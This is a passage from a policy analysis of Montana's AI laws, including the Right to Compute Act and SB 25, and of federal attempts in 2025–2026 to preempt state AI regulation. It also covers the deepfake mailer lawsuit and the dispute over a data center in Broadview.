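The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions that are mainly about policy out of budget bills, so Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the House moratorium as a condition of federal money. Under the text he released on June 5, states that enforced AI laws would lose access to BEAD, a $42.5 billion program to extend broadband. The text dropped the exemption for criminal penalties, according to Haykel, which would have put Montana's criminal laws on explicit deepfakes at risk too.

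The broadband condition gave rural states a particular reason to object. Barry Usher, a Republican state senator from Montana, joined Republican legislators from five other states at a press conference on June 26. Usher said that Montana needed the broadband money to bring internet access to everyone in a very large state, and that tying it to AI policy was "just the wrong way" for the federal government to control the states (Swift and Whitford, 2025, *State lawmakers blast proposed US moratorium on AI enforcement*).

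By then Cruz had renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and said it applied only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new money. Democrats argued that the wording still reached the entire broadband program. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, allowed the provision on June 27 on the condition that it affected only the $500 million, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill*. That limit mattered to a state like Montana, which could have turned down a small grant to keep its AI laws but could not easily have given up its main source of broadband money.

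Cruz then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican opponent of the moratorium, and they agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some laws, including those on child safety and on a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". An exempt law had to be generally applicable and could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. HB 513 might have qualified in part, but its rules on digital replicas would have been open to challenge. Cantwell again named Montana's election deepfake law among those that states could not enforce, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*.

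Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, saying it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She and Cantwell offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99–1 shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1.

### How each side used Montana

Montana was a minor example in this debate, and opponents of the moratorium cited its privacy and election deepfake laws. *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reports that at a June 18 press event with Blackburn and two state attorneys general, Cantwell listed Montana among states with privacy laws at risk. Her written summary added the election deepfake law. Neither the article nor the summary mentions Montana's best-known AI law, the Right to Compute Act, which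 would have been a weak example of a consumer protection under threat.

Some business leaders used Montana to argue for the moratorium. Western MT News' *Mountain West Leaders to Congress* describes a letter from executives in Montana, Washington and Idaho supporting the moratorium provision in the budget bill. One signer was William Junkermier, a vice president of Cerium Networks, a technology services company with offices in Billings and Helena. The executives warned that a use of AI that Montana allows "may violate Washington state law", and that only large companies could afford to handle such differences between states. Western MT News itself cited the Right to Compute Act as evidence of an emerging patchwork of state laws.

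The quoted passages identify no actual conflict between the two states' rules. A company can usually satisfy both by following the stricter one, so the issue is cost. Schneier on Security's essay *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (December 2025) countered that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already cope with local regulation. That comparison is only partly convincing because, as Frazier and Thierer noted, federal standards override conflicting state rules for many drugs and medical devices. But the moratorium would have created no such federal standard for AI.

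The better-known praise for Montana came after the Senate vote. Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative group that opposes tax increases, had supported the Senate moratorium while it was pending. In *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium*, the group's president, Grover Norquist, warned against letting states "run wild with overregulation". The group published its comparison of Montana and Utah with Colorado in August, when Colorado's special session opened.

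In that comparison, Americans for Tax Reform praised both states for "light-touch disclosure and consumer protection provisions". The moratorium it had backed would probably have suspended some of those provisions. Haykel thought it would likely suspend Utah's disclosure law, and Montana's election disclaimer was vulnerable for the same reason. Americans for Tax Reform also recommended "Utah- and Montana-style sandboxes", programs in which companies test products under relaxed rules, but Montana's Right to Compute Act doesn't create one.

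Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified to House subcommittees before and after the vote. In his May testimony, *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, he urged Congress to adopt the moratorium. He did not mention Montana, although the state's Right to Compute Act had been law for about a month. He supported his argument by citing Democratic governors who had doubts about state regulation, including Polis.

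On September 18, Thierer (2025) argued at length for federal preemption in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, and briefly suggested at the end that other states consider a right to compute like Montana's. By then Thierer also offered Congress a narrower alternative to a moratorium. It would override state rules on the most advanced AI models and state requirements for audits and impact assessments to prevent bias, but states could still regulate AI in policing, schools and elections. That plan would have blocked the core of Colorado's law while leaving Montana more room for SB 25 and much of HB 178.

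### Where the officials stood

Gianforte was one of 17 Republican governors who wrote to congressional leaders on June 27 (Republican governors, 2025). They supported the budget bill as a whole but asked Congress to remove the moratorium, which they said would "strip the right of any state to regulate this technology in any way". They gave Arkansas's laws on likeness and explicit images and Utah's disclosure law as examples of what states had done well, but did not name any Montana law.

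The governors overstated the moratorium's reach, since states could have kept enforcing general laws and, under Cruz's revised plan, could have refused the new money. Their better argument was that Congress was burying a major change in a budget bill "without a thoughtful public debate". Gianforte's signature is consistent with his signing of the Right to Compute Act, because a governor can want the state to restrain its own regulators and still object to Congress restraining them.

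Colorado Governor Polis, by contrast, had signed his state's law while asking for a "needed cohesive federal approach". By mid-May 2025 he had endorsed a federal moratorium, according to Thierer's testimony that month. Colorado's legislature had just failed to revise the law, and a moratorium would have spared Polis from carrying it out.

Among Montana's legislators, Usher's opposition is the clearest. The sponsors of the state's main AI laws had reasons both to support and to oppose the moratorium. Sen. Daniel Zolnikov told Pluribus News that there had been "a lot of very bad AI legislation", and the moratorium's supporters had a similar view of Colorado's law. But Zolnikov had also backed the privacy act whose profiling rules were at risk. Rep. Braxton Mitchell's HB 178 and parts of Cohenour's HB 513 and HB 514 may also have been at risk. According to the Flathead Beacon, Cohenour saw HB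 513 as protection against people who use AI to doctor recordings and photos.

Montana's members of Congress, all Republicans, left little record of their views. Senators Steve Daines and Tim Sheehy voted to remove the moratorium. The Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) identifies Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator who voted no. Daines's and Sheehy's votes are weak evidence of their views, because by then Cruz himself was urging senators to remove the moratorium. Both later voted for the whole bill, which passed 51–50 without it.

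Representatives Ryan Zinke and Troy Downing voted for the budget bill in May, when it contained the moratorium, and again on July 3, after the moratorium had been removed. The full House never voted on the moratorium separately. Most of the bill concerned taxes and spending. Tennessee state senator Bo Watson, who spoke at the same press conference as Usher, thought that most members of Congress "weren't really aware this was in the bill". None of Montana's four members of Congress appears to have taken a public position on the moratorium in 2025.

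### The attempt to use the defense bill

Supporters of preemption kept trying after the July vote. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for it, according to Inside Privacy. Cruz included a moratorium in a legislative framework in September, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). In November, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. Later that month, President Trump signed the executive order that criticized Colorado's law.

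## Whether federal preemption would protect Montana's approach or override it

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 relied on lawsuits and federal money to counter state AI laws, because only Congress or a court can cancel them. Trump told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force, which the Justice Department announced on January 9, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under its founding memo, the task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, for instance by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

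The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws. States on the list would lose the part of their federal broadband money that does not go into building networks, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. This threatened Montana less than the 2025 Senate text that worried state senator Barry Usher, because that text also put construction money at risk. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the list had been due by March 11. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the order criticized Colorado's law, saying the law "may even force AI models to produce false results".

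The order also required Trump's advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would not override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and state government's own use of AI. Such a bill would leave in place HB 178, Montana's law on government AI, and probably the rules on explicit deepfakes of minors. But these exemptions apply only to the draft bill. As written, the order lets the task force sue over state laws in the exempt categories.

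### The 2026 bills

The most detailed proposal in Congress was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the draft's release on June 4 and a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release.

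In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft with different terms. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither draft had become law by early December.

| Federal measure | Status | Effect on state AI laws | Montana laws most exposed |
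|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | In force | Lawsuits and loss of some federal money; no direct override | Election disclaimers (SB 25); profiling rules in the privacy act |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Draft, not enacted | Three-year suspension of laws on AI development | Possibly the rule in HB 513 for those who distribute replica tools |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Draft, not enacted | Override, alongside new federal duties | Depends on the wording; a broad version could reach most of what the 2025 moratorium would have |

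The June draft would probably have little effect on Montana's laws because the state regulates how people use AI and has almost no rules on how companies build it. The effect would still depend largely on the definition of "development". Tech Times described the bill as freezing consumer protections, which suggests it would reach further than that word implies.

### Whether Montana's companies need Congress's help

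State AI laws protect residents of the state that passed them, wherever the company is based. The argument that a light-touch state gains from preemption starts from this premise, which is sound. If a firm in Billings sells applicant-scoring software to an employer in Denver, it may have to supply the documentation that Colorado's replacement law requires from 2027, and Montana's legislature cannot exempt it.

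The courts probably won't give companies relief from other states' AI rules. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in tight confinement, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A state AI law that treats local and outside companies alike would be hard to attack on similar grounds, so companies that want relief have good reason to ask Congress.

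It is less clear that those rules cost Montana's companies much. A business with only local customers does not have to follow them. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies only to developers of the very largest models, and Colorado has dropped the testing and impact assessments that its critics found most expensive. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported in June 2026 that state legislators had retreated from broad laws, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, and were passing more targeted ones on matters such as chatbots used by children and AI at work. The patchwork is still growing, and a small company has more laws to track, but each new law tends to look more like Montana's than like Colorado's original.

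Supporters of preemption also assume that the federal standard would be light. The executive order does too. According to Baker Botts, its premise is that a patchwork of state laws impedes innovation more than a minimally burdensome national standard would. That may well be true, but Congress might not pass such a standard. The Senate draft includes a duty of care similar to the one central to Colorado's 2024 law, though it may cover very different companies and harms. Unlike Colorado's duty, a federal one would apply to a Montana company's business inside Montana.

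Supporters who think that states should never put general duties on AI might also want a federal law that keeps Montana from regulating AI, because a later state legislature could repeal the Right to Compute Act but not the federal law.

Broad federal preemption fits badly with Sen. Daniel Zolnikov's plan to allow new technology first and add narrow restrictions later. It would still allow the technology, but it would take away the state's power to add the restrictions. Montana used that power for deepfakes, which it legislated on only after the technology had become cheap and common. Suspending the power for ten years, or even three, could cover the whole period in which the next such harm appears.

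The opposing argument, that preemption would remove protections Montana already has, is stronger the more broadly Congress writes the law. It was strong against the 2025 moratorium, which would probably have suspended the right to opt out of automated profiling. It is much weaker against a bill that really is limited to AI development, but a bill that narrow would also leave in place most of Colorado's rules for employers and lenders, which an ordinary Montana business is most likely to face. Congress could hardly free Montana's companies from Colorado's rules on automated decisions without endangering Montana's own profiling rules, because both regulate the same thing. On the proposals so far, Montana would either gain little from preemption or lose some of its own protections in exchange.

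The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, suggested that this may be the start of an effort to preempt state laws through litigation, since bills in Congress had failed. In one respect, lawsuits are better for a light-touch state than a moratorium, because the government has to pick a law and show that it is unlawful, and a state with few general rules has few laws to challenge.

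### Where Montana's officials stood in 2026

Governor Greg Gianforte does not appear to have taken a public position on either bill, so the governors' letter of June 2025 remains the best evidence of his view. A stand-alone bill with hearings would address that letter's complaint about burying preemption in a budget, but not its complaint that Congress was stripping states of their right to regulate.

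Gianforte did join one of Trump's AI initiatives. In July, the Montana Governor's Office announced in *Gov. Gianforte Signs Ratepayer Protection Pledge to Protect Montana Consumers* (2026) that he had signed a pledge under which AI companies pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need, whether or not they use the power. The announcement does not mention state AI laws.

The record of Montana's legislators and members of Congress on the 2026 proposals is no clearer. Both of the state's House seats and Steve Daines's Senate seat were on the ballot in November, so the delegation's 2025 votes are a poor guide to what Montana's members will do in the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws standing but thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. If so, supporters of Montana's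 approach have more reason to worry about what Congress would put in place of state laws.

### The election deepfake law in court

In 2026, Montana lost part of its power to enforce one of its AI laws, though Congress played no role. Accountability in State Government, a political committee whose treasurer is former Republican state legislator Dan Bartel, mailed voters altered images of legislators to criticize their votes. *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents the plaintiffs, describes one set of mailers that showed candidates with pride flags and preferred-pronoun pins. Another mailer showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, a comment on support for a higher gas tax.

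Three candidates complained under SB 25, which requires certain AI-altered images of candidates to carry a disclaimer close to an election. Commissioner of Political Practices Chris Gallus, who enforces Montana's campaign laws, opened inquiries. On May 6 Bartel and the committee sued Gallus, Attorney General Austin Knudsen and the Lewis and Clark County attorney.

The law exempts satire, and in August Gallus conceded that the mailers qualified. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* quotes his finding that the images "fall squarely" within definitions of satire and reports that he would dismiss the complaints. By then, roughly four months had passed since the first complaint, and the primary was over. The exemption gives speakers limited protection during a campaign if they can rely on it only after an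 investigation.

US District Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction on September 16. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, Watters held that Gallus's promise to dismiss the complaints did not end the dispute, and that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that SB 25 violates the First Amendment. The law restricts speech based on content and viewpoint, so the judge applied strict scrutiny. She found that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but that Montana had not tailored the law narrowly enough to serve it.

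According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), SB 25 covers depictions meant to harm a candidate's or party's reputation or "otherwise deceive a voter". This wording helps explain the finding about viewpoint, because the law requires a disclaimer on an altered image meant to damage a candidate but may not require one on an image meant only to flatter.

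But Sen. Janet Ellis, the Helena Democrat who sponsored SB 25, told KTVQ (2026) that the makers of the mailers "started with a real image of the candidates" and then added the pride symbols. A voter could take such a picture for a real photograph, and a disclaimer would correct the mistake without banning the ad. A state still has to justify requiring a speaker to carry its message, however, and a law limited to realistic images that falsely show a candidate doing or saying something would have been easier to defend.

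The order protects only Bartel and the committee. Watters cited *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited judges' power to block a policy for people who are not parties to a case. Montana can still enforce SB 25 against everyone else while the case continues, but another campaign facing a complaint could cite the ruling and ask for the same relief.

The decision also bears on the Right to Compute Act, which sets nearly the same test and counts protection against harmful deepfakes as a compelling interest. Watters's ruling shows that a compelling interest is not enough, because the state had a strong reason to regulate and still lost on tailoring. A broad AI law would struggle to pass the test, since one of Montana's narrowest failed it, at least provisionally.

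### The data center dispute at Broadview

The Right to Compute Act has had its most visible effect on land use. In August 2025, Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data center at Broadview, in Yellowstone County. Residents objected over water and electricity rates, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require that two-thirds of county voters approve any data center. *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) quotes the chair of the county commission, Mark Morse, who described being "between a rock and a hard spot" and added, "We don't know what we have the power to do."

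In July, Deputy County Attorney Steve Williams warned county commissioners that the petition might also conflict with the state constitution. News From The States reports that Williams relied on *Treasure County v. Edlund*, in which the Montana Supreme Court ruled that a citizens' initiative on wind farms exceeded the zoning authority granted to counties. The commissioners voted unanimously to ask a court about the petition. If Williams is right, the petition would fail even if the legislature repealed the Right to Compute Act.

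A later initiative would make the county disclose its communications with anyone in the data center industry. Tollefson (2026) reported in October, in *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center*, that the county has sued over this initiative too. The Act has little bearing on a disclosure rule like this, because the rule doesn't restrict anyone's computing.

Commissioners might have more room to act than voters. Solberg, a Broadview resident, told the Missoula Current that commissioners suggested an interim zoning ordinance to pause construction, then did not act after she submitted signatures from neighboring landowners. She called it a "wild goose chase". The Act could matter here because a pause that applied only to data centers might count as a restriction on the use of computational resources.

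Defenders of the Act can point out that it lists data center nuisances among the compelling interests that justify regulation. A county could therefore limit noise or protect wells if it had evidence of a problem and its rule addressed that problem. General limits on water use or building height that apply to any industrial plant would be even easier to defend. A blanket ban, or a vote on every data center regardless of its effects, would be much harder to defend.

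An older Montana law supports the view that counties keep some power. Montana Code Annotated's *76-2-1003. Right to mine digital assets* (2025) forbids cities and counties to impose requirements on cryptocurrency mines "that are not also requirements for data centers" in the same area. That wording assumes local governments can impose requirements on data centers. A county attorney can also tell fairly exactly what the mining law prohibits, whereas Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-204. Right to compute* (2025) sets only a general test that a judge has to apply.

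Like the federal moratorium, the Act limits what a lower level of government may regulate. The moratorium would have barred enforcement outright, while the Act lets a county regulate if it can justify the rule. The legal relationship also differs, because counties get their powers from the state, but states do not get theirs from Congress. The Act goes further than the moratorium in that it has no end date and covers every kind of computing. Because the test for justifying a rule is uncertain, it can work much like a ban for a county that cannot afford a long lawsuit. Montana's leaders can defend both the Act and their opposition to the moratorium on legal grounds, but people in Broadview have a complaint much like the one Gianforte made to Congress.

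The legislature could settle the matter when it meets in early 2027 by stating which local rules the Act permits. As of early December 2026, no draft bill to amend the Act or to regulate AI decisions by private companies seems to be public. Slotnick, a commissioner in another county facing questions about data centers, told the Flathead Beacon that AI companies would probably lobby legislators and urged residents to go to Helena and do the same.

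Legislators in other states have also taken an interest in the Act. MultiState described a "small movement" for a right to compute when Montana's Act became law, and New Hampshire legislators proposed adding such a right to their state constitution. It is unclear how many of these proposals have since passed.
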